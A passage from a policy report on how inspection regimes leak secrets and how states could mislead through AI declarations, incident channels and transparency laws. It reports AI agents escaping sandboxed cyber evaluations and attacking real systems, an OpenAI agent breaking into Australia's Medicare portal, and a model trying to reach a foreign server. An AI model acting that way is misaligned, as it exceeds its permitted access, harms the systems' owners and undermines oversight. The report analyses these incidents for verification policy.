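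Washington told neither Ekeus nor Butler. Officials said they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control and accepted it, partly because they thought discovery unlikely. By May 1997, little more than a year after the relays began working, an Iranian agent in Baghdad had noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed that Americans were running a listening operation from the UN headquarters there. Britain intercepted his report and asked the NSA about it. According to Gellman's sources, the NSA gave no explanation.

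### How much is established

American officials confirmed the first operation. Gellman's account of the second relied on documents and unnamed officials. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quoted White House spokesman David Leavy, who acknowledged intelligence gathering but said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM. He would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been left uninformed. Ekeus doubted the antenna story because Iraqi counterintelligence officers were always taking the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas.

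Three years later Ekeus did accuse Washington of misusing the inspections. According to BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002), he told Swedish radio that the Americans had sought information on how Iraq's security services were organised and on where Saddam was, which would be useful to anyone who wanted to kill him. Iraq's ambassador, Aldouri (2002), circulated Iraq's translation of his remarks at the UN in a letter, *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*. In this translation, Ekeus says the Americans got two people onto his staff as experts, but he doesn't think they achieved their aim, and that Iraq had no proof for its accusations against him.

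Less dramatic leaks were probably more common. In a 2000 oral history interview for the United Nations, Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, described how much information the national experts on its staff had taken home: "Frankly, a lot." Their contracts forbade this, but he called the system imperfect. UNSCOM relied on them because it needed people who understood ballistic missiles, and most of those people worked for governments.

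Iraq spied on the inspectors too. When Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal defected to Jordan in 1995, Ekeus brought a Syrian translator to their first meeting. Kamal demanded that the man leave and said Iraq had been paying a Syrian translator at UNSCOM. Duelfer wasn't sure this was the right man, but he later confirmed another case beyond doubt. Duelfer found that the UN could hardly dismiss an employee on a defector's word, but he could send home an expert on loan with one telephone call. Hiring all inspectors directly, the obvious remedy, would therefore make suspected spies harder to remove.

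### What it did to the inspections

In December 1998 Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating and withdrew his staff, and American and British forces then bombed Iraq for four days. Conversino (2005), in *Operation DESERT FOX*, writes that the planners benefited from the extensive information UNSCOM had gathered on Iraq's weapons programmes and security apparatus. Inspectors' ordinary records of where hard-to-replace missile equipment stood were enough to help the planners choose what to hit. Of the 97 sites struck, 11 belonged to the weapons industry and 18 to the security forces. Åke Sellström, a Swedish former inspector, told the NZ Herald that some targets were bombed only a week after inspectors had checked them.

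The spying revelations came after the inspectors had left, so they did not end the inspections, but they made a return harder. In January, Butler had answered the charge of spying with "Absolutely not!", according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). In the March article, Gellman quoted him as telling associates that, if the new allegations were true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, expected the charges to strengthen calls for UNSCOM's abolition. The Security Council replaced it with a new body in December 1999, and inspectors did not return until November 2002. The scandal was one cause among several, since Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM from the beginning, and Russia, France and China wanted to ease the sanctions.

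In March 1999, a UN Security Council panel called for the UN to employ more of the inspectors directly and to buy monitoring technology independently. It also wanted the relationship with intelligence services to be "one-way only", meaning the services could give inspectors information but get none back.

Ekeus recalled in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000) that routine monitoring of known sites had led to few disputes with Iraq, while searches for undeclared sites had led to many. If Gellman's account is right, the Americans hid their antennas in the routine monitoring system, which Iraq had found easier to accept than the searches.

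### Open Skies: photographs by consent

Eisenhower proposed Open Skies at the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955, and Khrushchev told him the same day that it was an espionage plot. Khrushchev had reason to worry, because aerial photographs that show no surprise attack is coming can also help to plan one. Within two weeks the United States flew the first U-2, and a year later it began using the plane to photograph Soviet territory without permission.

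The idea came back after the Cold War, when NATO and former Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Open Skies in 1992. The treaty let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's whole territory at short notice. It limited cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck, infrared sensors to 50 centimetres, and radar to three metres. Other members could examine each aircraft before certifying it, officers of the observed state flew on board, and every member could buy copies of the pictures. Members had flown more than 1,500 missions by 2020.

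American officials complained that Russia was restricting flights under the Open Skies Treaty. For example, it capped the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and refused one over a large military exercise in 2019. Officials also worried about what Russia learned from its own flights. In 2016 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that these gave Russia valuable intelligence on bases, ports and other infrastructure. When Washington announced its withdrawal in May 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Moscow appeared to be using images from the flights to plan precision strikes on infrastructure.

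Pompeo published no evidence for this claim. It is plausible, but the Open Skies Treaty allowed flights to photograph infrastructure, and by 2015 anyone could buy satellite pictures about as sharp. Aircraft still had advantages, because they could fly under cloud and choose their route. The United States also had much better spy satellites than Russia, so Russia probably gained more from each flight. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, and Russia followed a year later.

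### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

Iran has made similar accusations against the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, but so far they have not been confirmed as those in Iraq were. In January 2012 a bomb in Tehran killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant. An Iranian diplomat told the Security Council that the killers might have used information from UN bodies, including interviews by IAEA inspectors. That September Fereydoon Abbasi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, claimed that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency. He pointed out that inspectors had asked for a surprise visit to the Fordow plant hours after explosives cut its power lines. The timing does not establish a link, since an explosion is also a good reason for a visit.

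The IAEA has rejected accusations against its staff. When Iran barred two inspectors in 2010, the agency said it had full confidence in their professionalism. In 2019 Iran stopped an inspector at the entrance to Natanz, claiming that a detector had found traces of explosives on her. The agency disputed Iran's account and called it unacceptable that Iran had briefly prevented her from leaving the country.

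The dispute became much more serious in June 2025, when Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several nuclear scientists. Iranian officials and media accused Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, of working with Israel and helping to justify the attack with a critical report. Grossi replied that the report was no basis for military action and that the decision to attack was political. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left.

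No public evidence shows that an inspector gave Iranian secrets to Israel. But the smaller complaint that confidential IAEA reports on Iran leak is well founded, since they usually reach journalists within hours of going to member states. A government that fears for its scientists can't tell from outside whether other information leaks too.

### Inspections that caused no such scandal

Under the INF Treaty, up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors lived outside an American plant in Magna, Utah. Both groups measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. At Votkinsk the Americans also used an X-ray scanner, under terms negotiated to protect the design of other missiles. In March 1990 Soviet officials sent missiles out unscanned during an argument over how the scanner should operate, but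 the inspections continued.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who check compliance with the 1997 chemical weapons ban, have visited thousands of industrial sites. Each state gets the names of proposed inspectors in advance and can reject any of them. It can also examine their equipment and refuse items not on the approved list.

| | UNSCOM | Open Skies | INF portals | Chemical weapons ban |
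|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sent the inspectors** | The UN, mostly with experts on loan | Governments, openly | Governments, openly | An international organisation |
| **Who controlled the equipment** | Largely the United States | All members could examine it | Both sides agreed on it | Inspectors, from an approved list |
| **Could the host inspect in return?** | No | Yes | Yes | Every member is open to inspection |
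| **What inspectors looked for** | Anything banned, anywhere in Iraq | Whatever the permitted sensors showed | Banned missiles leaving one plant | Mostly chemicals at declared sites |

Reciprocity probably did a lot to discourage spying. If Americans had hidden antennas in the equipment at Votkinsk, Moscow could have done the same in Utah or ended the arrangement. Iraq had no inspectors in the United States and would have faced more sanctions or bombing if it had expelled UNSCOM. Washington also wanted to overthrow Saddam, which made information about his guards and movements unusually valuable to it.

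These quieter regimes also required less of their inspectors. INF inspectors did not search the Soviet Union for undeclared missiles, and no state has ever used its right under the chemical weapons ban to demand a "challenge" inspection of a suspect site. The regimes' good record is therefore weak evidence of how inspectors would behave if they had to search for something hidden. It also does not prove that nobody spied, since INF inspectors were government officers who reported home and certainly noticed more than the size of the vehicles they measured.

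### When the holder becomes the target

Even if every inspector is honest, a disclosure creates another copy of the information that may be easier to steal than the original. On 9 December 2020, the European Medicines Agency, which advises the European Commission on whether to allow the sale of medicines, reported a cyberattack while it was assessing the first Covid-19 vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech announced that the intruders had accessed documents from their application. No one had broken into the companies' own systems, but the companies had to give the agency the data to get their vaccine approved.

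In January 2021 some of the stolen material appeared online. The EMA said that someone had altered some of the correspondence before publishing it, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. The theft had also supplied material for disinformation, which the genuine documents made more believable. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant later attributed one intrusion to Russian intelligence and an earlier one to Chinese spies, but the EMA never publicly confirmed either attribution.

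Hackers and spies have also targeted arms inspectorates. In 2012 hackers published the contact details of more than a hundred experts who had worked with the IAEA, and the agency acknowledged that the details had come from an old server. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its wireless network in the boot of their car. The OPCW was then working on the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, which Britain blamed on Russia.

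### What an AI evaluator could take away

No treaty lets one state's inspectors into another's AI laboratories, but companies already let outside evaluators test their models. How much an outsider could steal depends on the kind of access they have.

| Access | What it exposes to a dishonest evaluator or a thief |
|---|---|
| Sending questions to a released model | Little that an ordinary customer couldn't find out |
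| Testing an unreleased model without its safeguards | How far ahead the developer is, and a tool for attacks |
| Examining the model's internal workings | Training techniques, and the weights themselves if the evaluator can copy them |
| Reading training code and records | Methods, failed experiments and the amount of computing power used |
| Interviewing staff | Who knows what, and who might be open to bribery or pressure |
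| Auditing security | A list of the weaknesses a thief would need |

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte and could be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. Interviews expose less at once, but a spy service that wants a permanent source may value the names it learns from them more than the weights.

Most evaluators today get limited access and little time. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, warned that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control. AVERI, an institute launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. AVERI has run a pilot to show one way of providing that access,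 according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment. The missile inspectors at Votkinsk, by contrast, lived outside the factory fence.

Laboratories have already had trouble with outside testers, though not with spies. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models got out of cyber evaluations and reached the open internet, where some of them attacked real systems. All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. Such commitments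 should prevent careless mistakes but would do little against a spy, who would sign them in bad faith, as some UNSCOM staff presumably signed their contracts.

Vetting evaluators is difficult for the reason Duelfer gave. The people who can judge a frontier model have mostly worked for its developer's competitors or for governments. A laboratory can check for criminal records, foreign payments and conflicts of interest, but an evaluator on loan from a state will still have an employer who wants to know what they saw. If Washington and Beijing ever exchanged evaluators, each would have to assume that the other's evaluators were reporting what they saw to their own government.

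There is no public case of an AI evaluator passing secrets to a government, though it remains possible. The documented cases involve people with better access. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files on the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. Refusing outside audits would not have stopped him, because he was an employee. If a laboratory's own staff can take its secrets, admitting a few well-supervised evaluators adds relatively little risk.

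The risk that information will be stolen from whoever holds it is better documented and harder to avoid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has a 2% chance each year of having a sensitive report stolen, and that it sends copies to five evaluators and regulators who each have a 5% chance. The chance that at least one copy is stolen in a year rises to about 24%. An institute that tests several companies' models is also a better target than any one of the companies, because its files show how the models compare.

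A laboratory can avoid creating extra copies of its documents by making evaluators read them on its own machines. The United States did something similar with UNSCOM, whose staff could look at American satellite images but not take them away. This protects against a break-in at the evaluator's office, but not against an evaluator who remembers what they read and passes it on.

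## How could a state mislead through AI declarations and incident channels, and what would expose it?

Visitors can misuse the access they get, as American intelligence did in Iraq. A government can also mislead a rival without any visit, through the reports it files and the messages it sends, even if most of what it reports is true.

A state might take foreign guests to a showcase laboratory where engineers test every system for months, while a team elsewhere trains systems without such tests. It might declare only ninety of its hundred large computing sites. It might propose talks on restraint so that its rival holds back while they negotiate. It might order a break-in and, once caught, claim that an AI agent had escaped its controls and done it.

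### The runaway agent

That last story became believable in 2026, when it apparently happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files.

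OpenAI's security staff had logged the intrusion by 12 August while reviewing billions of past runs. They reported it on 10 September, 83 days after it happened, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. Government staff opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and ordered investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach, but he did not accuse OpenAI or Washington of spying.

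Beijing might have judged the same explanation differently. Australian technicians could confirm how the agent got in, but not what its developers had told it to do, because only OpenAI held those records. OpenAI offered supporting evidence, but a spy agency could offer forged records. The agent went after medical spending figures and tried another health agency first, which fitted the innocent account. But it also listed the server's files and created a small test file, as a spy exploring a new target would. OpenAI had won a Pentagon contract in 2025, so a Chinese official would have had some reason to doubt that the company acted alone.

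In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, experts from both countries warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders could have only minutes to decide whether the rival had attacked. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by the newspaper, thinks it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

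The timing of the explanation is evidence of whether it is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government whose agent really escaped would report it before the victim noticed 60% of the time, and that a government that had ordered the break-in would do so 5% of the time. A rival that starts out 80% sure of an attack should be only 25% sure after an early report. If the report comes only after the victim has complained, guilty and innocent governments are about equally likely to send it, and the rival should stay at 80%. OpenAI reported before Canberra had noticed anything, which counts in its favour. However, guilty governments can learn this too. If they began reporting early 30% of the time, an early report would leave the rival 67% sure of an attack.

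Blaming an AI agent also means admitting where the intrusion came from, so a state has little reason to do it while it can still deny everything. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* recounts a New York Times report of 4 December 2026 that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies. The Chinese embassy said that China opposes hacking and accused others of spreading disinformation, without mentioning a runaway program.

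In November two American senators cited a report by the Canadian company Cohere that a Chinese-developed Qwen model had tried to connect to a server in China during testing, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). The attempt could have come from a planted back door, a badly behaved agent or a routine request that nobody had switched off, and it isn't clear from the senators' account which it was.

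Holding states responsible for what their agents do is one way to make the excuse less useful. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, one of the experts in that dialogue, proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Under such a rule, a government that blamed its agent would be admitting to another violation, that an AI rather than a human had started the attack.

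### Bolshakov's message

Governments can use a direct line to lie to each other as easily as to warn each other. From May 1961 Robert Kennedy, the US attorney general and the president's brother, regularly met Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working in Washington under cover as a journalist. They passed messages between President Kennedy and Khrushchev without involving diplomats. In early October 1962 Bolshakov delivered Khrushchev's assurance that the Soviet Union was sending Cuba only defensive weapons. By then it had already shipped missiles to Cuba that could reach Washington with nuclear warheads.

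Bolshakov apparently didn't know about the missiles. Neither did the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who had given Robert Kennedy a similar assurance in September, so both men could give their assurances sincerely. The message also matched what most American analysts believed, since an intelligence estimate that September had judged it unlikely that Moscow would put such missiles in Cuba. John McCone, the head of the CIA, disagreed but had little proof. American U-2 planes had avoided western Cuba for about six weeks, mainly for fear of new anti-aircraft missiles.

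On 14 October a U-2 finally photographed the missile sites. Four days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told President Kennedy in the White House that Soviet aid was purely defensive, unaware that Kennedy had seen the pictures.

The Kennedys stopped trusting Bolshakov but kept using private channels. On 27 October Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin and privately promised that the United States would withdraw its missiles from Turkey, which helped end the crisis.

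An AI incident channel would have the same weakness if its staff knew only what their security services had told them. Comparing several channels wouldn't necessarily help. In 1962 Americans heard the same false story from a spy, an ambassador and a foreign minister, because it all came from the same leadership. Washington and Beijing may soon hear from each other on two lines, since they also agreed in September 2026 to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

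### Talking to gain time

Either side could also use the talks themselves to delay the other. SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because, he says, a slowdown would help China catch up. By that reasoning, a trailing state gains from any negotiation that makes the leading state pause, even without signing anything.

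The evidence from 2026 is about chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, citing American media reports, says Trump put off tougher chip limits around the November summit. When asked about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, Trump said he didn't think you wanted to insult China just before arriving there.

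Yet his administration tightened the chip restrictions just before the summit. Beijing has also sought relief from export controls openly, which is ordinary diplomacy. Doing so would be deceptive only if China offered restraint it didn't intend to practise. A government can protect itself by keeping its existing policy until it gets something it can check.

### How many chips could a state hide?

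Outsiders who visit a showcase laboratory or receive an incomplete list of sites may miss work done elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes checking that declared work is what the state claims from checking that there is no undeclared work. Perfect checks on the laboratory would do only the first. For the second, outsiders have to account for all use of known data centres and establish that no hidden ones exist, which usually starts with counting chips.

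If a state declares 1,000,000 chips, each as powerful as an Nvidia H100, and foreign analysts can estimate its true total only to within 10%, it could own 1,100,000 and no one could prove it. Running at 35% of full speed, as in the earlier calculation, the extra 100,000 chips would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 33 days. That is the threshold in California's law on frontier models, among others.

A patient cheat would need far fewer chips.

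| Length of the hidden run | Undeclared chips needed for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Share of the declared total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 110,000 | 11% |
| 90 days | 37,000 | 3.7% |
| One year | 9,000 | 0.9% |

Analysts would have to be accurate to within 1% to rule out the year-long run by counting alone. A site with 9,000 chips would also be slightly too small for open-source researchers to find reliably. But by outside estimates, the largest training runs of 2025 were several times bigger than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so a state that spent a year on a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run would have a model well behind the frontier.

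Hidden chips become more of a concern as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, 9,000 hidden chips would do next year what takes 27,000 now.

Stricter limits are even harder to check this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which about 370 chips could reach in 90 days. No count could be accurate to within a few hundred chips, so the agreement would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Intelligence and police agencies would find existing chips by combining supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, power monitoring, inspections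 and whistleblowers.

### How good are the counts now?

The 10% in the example is generous. China is the hardest large case because American export controls have pushed part of its chip trade out of sight.

| What analysts tried to count | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled to China through 2025, in H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million (90% confidence) |
| The part of that supported by indictments and press investigations | Nearly 300,000 | A minimum, since much smuggling goes undetected |
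| H100s that sellers on three Chinese online marketplaces had in stock, December 2024 | About 100,000 | "Patchy and likely unreliable" |
| Huawei's output in 2026, in units of Nvidia's newer B300 chip | 62,000 to 160,000 | The high figure is 2.6 times the low one |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch estimates that the documented chips equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which puts that stock at around 1.2 million. Smuggled chips could then make up from a fifth to more than half of China's total. The marketplace figure is from CNAS (2025), which based it on 132 listings, and the Huawei range is an Institute for Progress estimate cited by the Hudson Institute.

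These ranges reflect the uncertainty in outsiders' estimates. They don't show that Beijing has lied about its chips, because it has made no declaration. Beijing may not know the total either. Smugglers avoid leaving formal records, so a Chinese official who added up every invoice and customs form in good faith could still sign a declaration that was wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips.

Analysts also make mistakes when nobody is hiding anything. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its worldwide count of AI chips by owner, after finding that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a catch-all category. The error had added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total, as many chips as the state in the example declared.

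Sales records are a better guide to a country's stock of some chips than of others. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports more confidence in figures for chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, such as the H800, because nearly all of them went there. Older chips like the A100 were sold worldwide, so analysts have to guess China's share. Barnett expects newly made chips to be easier to track than those already sold, because only a few factories can make them. A state that foresaw an agreement could therefore gain by stockpiling chips beforehand and declaring only part of its stock when the agreement began.

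Comparing two countries' records can reveal what one of them omits. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 107,000 chips. Epoch describes the gap as consistent with smuggling, but the gap doesn't prove it, because countries often classify or value the same goods differently. The method works only while both customs services publish honest figures.

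### Power, buildings and people

Power use can reveal hidden chips. With their servers and cooling, 100,000 H100s would draw roughly 140 megawatts, and a site that size needs substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. But the 9,000 chips in the year-long run would need about 13 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger checks. Military sites are harder to verify, because a state may refuse to let anyone confirm what is inside them, even if it has no AI chips there.

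The people working on a secret AI project could expose it. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and espionage among their six main checks, and note that whistleblowing needs no new technology. Its success depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. Barnett adds that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to move the best of them into a secret project unnoticed. A state could get round this by using the same researchers for open and secret work.

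Analysts can also check declarations across years, since each one should equal the previous one plus new chips minus retired ones. Suppose their estimates of each year's new chips are typically off by 10% in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and over four similar years the estimate of the total is typically off by only 5%. A state that hid 10% of its new chips every year would then begin to stand out. But a mistake like the one Epoch corrected would repeat every year and look exactly like cheating.

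### Is a declaration that can be faked worth having?

A false declaration harms the recipient only if it changes what the recipient does. If China declared 1,000,000 chips, but American planners could not rule out 1,100,000 and kept planning for that many, the declaration would gain Beijing nothing. It would do harm only once politicians treated the lower figure as settled.

Even a partly false list can be useful. A large data centre is evidence of a lie only if the state has declared its sites and left that one out. Analysts can also use the list to decide where to look. If they were watching 120 buildings that might hold AI chips and the state declared 100 of them, they could spend more of their time on the other 20. A defector might eventually expose one of those, as defectors exposed the Soviet germ laboratories.

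But an honest state would sometimes appear to be hiding chips. If analysts' estimates fall within 10% of the truth nine times out of ten, about one in twenty will be more than 10% too high. Over ten annual declarations, an honest state would have a 40% chance of appearing to hide chips at least once. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it treated a similar appearance of concealment as proof. A declaration system therefore needs a private way to ask about a discrepancy before anyone makes an accusation.

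Requiring detail can make incident reports harder to fake. OpenAI's email described how its model had got the server to carry out instructions without a password, so the Australians could close the hole. A spy who sent the same email would have lost access. An early, detailed report is therefore stronger evidence of good faith than a vague apology after discovery, which gives up almost nothing. But hackers who had already copied what they wanted, or who had a second way in, could still send a detailed report without losing much.

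A state could also hide a deliberate operation behind slow reporting. OpenAI took 29 days to report an intrusion it had already logged, and a state could use a similar delay as cover. A deadline counted from the day of discovery would help only if the recipient could check that day. Kahn (2026), in *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline*, doubts that a hotline would do much to contain an AI system that had copied itself around the world, but thinks a warning might give the other country time to protect its banks. Such a warning could help even if the recipient didn't believe the sender's account of how the attack began.

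## How do domestic AI transparency laws deal with national security secrets?

A government can warn a rival only about what it knows, and companies hold most of the information about AI. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that American and Chinese frontier developers don't currently give their governments the information an incident channel would need. Domestic laws are starting to fill that gap. Legislators wrote them mainly to protect their own citizens, but foreign intelligence services can read whatever the laws make public. The laws therefore also let companies withhold some information.

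### Three American states

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, applies to developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train a model. Those with annual revenues above $500 million have the heaviest duties. According to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they decide that a model is dangerous, what they do about it and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, which they can include in a system card.

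California's Office of Emergency Services receives other information in confidence, exempt from the state's public records law. Every three months, large developers send it a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in immediate danger. Foreign analysts can therefore read about released models, while the state also receives some information about unreleased ones.

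A developer may black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States. It has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. The developer decides what to remove, and the law doesn't require it to get approval or show the full version to an official.

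Under the incident rule, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would normally not have to report a foreign spy who copied a frontier model and hurt nobody. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have qualified either, since, judging by published accounts, it injured nobody. The law also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from the risks that developers must assess, which leaves out most of what the Pentagon might do with a company's model.

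New York copied much of this. Its governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same grounds for redaction and definition of an incident. But it cuts the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and requires large developers to tell a state office who owns them, including anyone with a stake of 5% or more if the company is private.

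Illinois went further with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an outside auditor to see the unredacted versions of everything a large developer publishes. The developer can make auditors read these on its premises without taking notes or copies, and the state gets only a redacted audit report. The auditor will therefore be able to judge whether a redacted passage needed to be secret, though the developer pays the auditor's fee.

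Two requirements of the Illinois law would also be useful to a foreign intelligence service. The audit report has to list the people who took part, so unless the developer redacts the names before publishing, it would identify outsiders who have seen a laboratory's secrets. The law also requires machine-readable summaries to make companies' claims easier to verify, but foreign analysts could process these summaries just as easily.

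All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could also help rival governments, because a statement that a company can be punished for falsifying is better evidence than a voluntary one. But the penalties are small. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers can also still redact true information they don't want to disclose.

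The states also differ in whom the regulator may share incident reports with. California and Illinois list their own legislatures, governors and agencies, as well as the federal government. New York allows its office to share reports with "other governmental entities" and doesn't limit these to American ones. Under any of the three laws, a developer's warning would most naturally reach the Chinese government through the US federal government, which has no duty to pass it on.

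### Brussels and Beijing

The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system sold to both banks and armies remains covered in its civilian use. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including the computing power used in training and the length of the run, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Those two figures were among the inputs used in an earlier section to calculate that a declared run had used between 70,000 and 100,000 chips.

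American and Chinese companies that sell models in Europe may therefore have to give a foreign authority some figures that the three American state laws don't require. Most of this stays out of public view. The Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests, to request only data they strictly need, and to delete it afterwards. The public gets a summary of the training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice, a voluntary way of complying, and Meta refused. Under the code, developers of the riskiest models also send the AI Office full safety reports. They publish summaries when doing so helps manage the risk, and can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards.

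Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, including for misleading answers. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $600 million. The Commission's information requests that month concerned security practices. A description of how a laboratory guards its weights is useful to a thief as well as a regulator, and the theft from the European Medicines Agency shows that a confidentiality clause doesn't protect a file from hackers.

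China's rules give the regulator wide access to information and the public very little. Under interim measures from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials can ask where the training data came from, how much there was and how the algorithm works, and they must keep any state or trade secrets they learn confidential. The CAC publishes a list of approved services, which had 346 entries by the end of March 2025 and gives little beyond each service's name, company and date. The measures cover only models offered to the Chinese public, so the list gives no information about military systems.

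China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence, and officials decide what falls under it. The revision also protects "work secrets", which are information that agencies produce or obtain in their work and whose release would do some harm. A developer's file at the CAC could easily fit that description. A 2021 law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval, so a Chinese developer might need the Chinese government's approval to answer a demand from EU regulators.

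Chinese laboratories have still published weights and detailed papers, because officials have not treated that work as secret, though they could start to. Lee and Hedlin add that Beijing has more power over companies than ability to judge their models. Several ministries share the oversight, some lack technical staff, and many of the best experts work in institutes that can't compel a company to open its records.

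| | What the public can read | What only a regulator or auditor sees | What the rules leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, New York** | Safety framework; risk summary with each new model | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Redacted passages; lawful federal activity |
| **Illinois (from 2028)** | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Auditor: unredacted documents. State: incident reports and risk summaries | Lawful federal activity |
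| **European Union** | Summary of training data; some safety summaries | Training compute, full safety reports, incident reports | Systems used only for military or security purposes |
| **China** | Names of approved services and their providers | Security assessments; details of data and algorithms | Models not offered to the Chinese public |
| **US federal government** | Nothing that AI-specific law requires | Results of voluntary tests | Models that companies don't submit |

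### Washington tests in private

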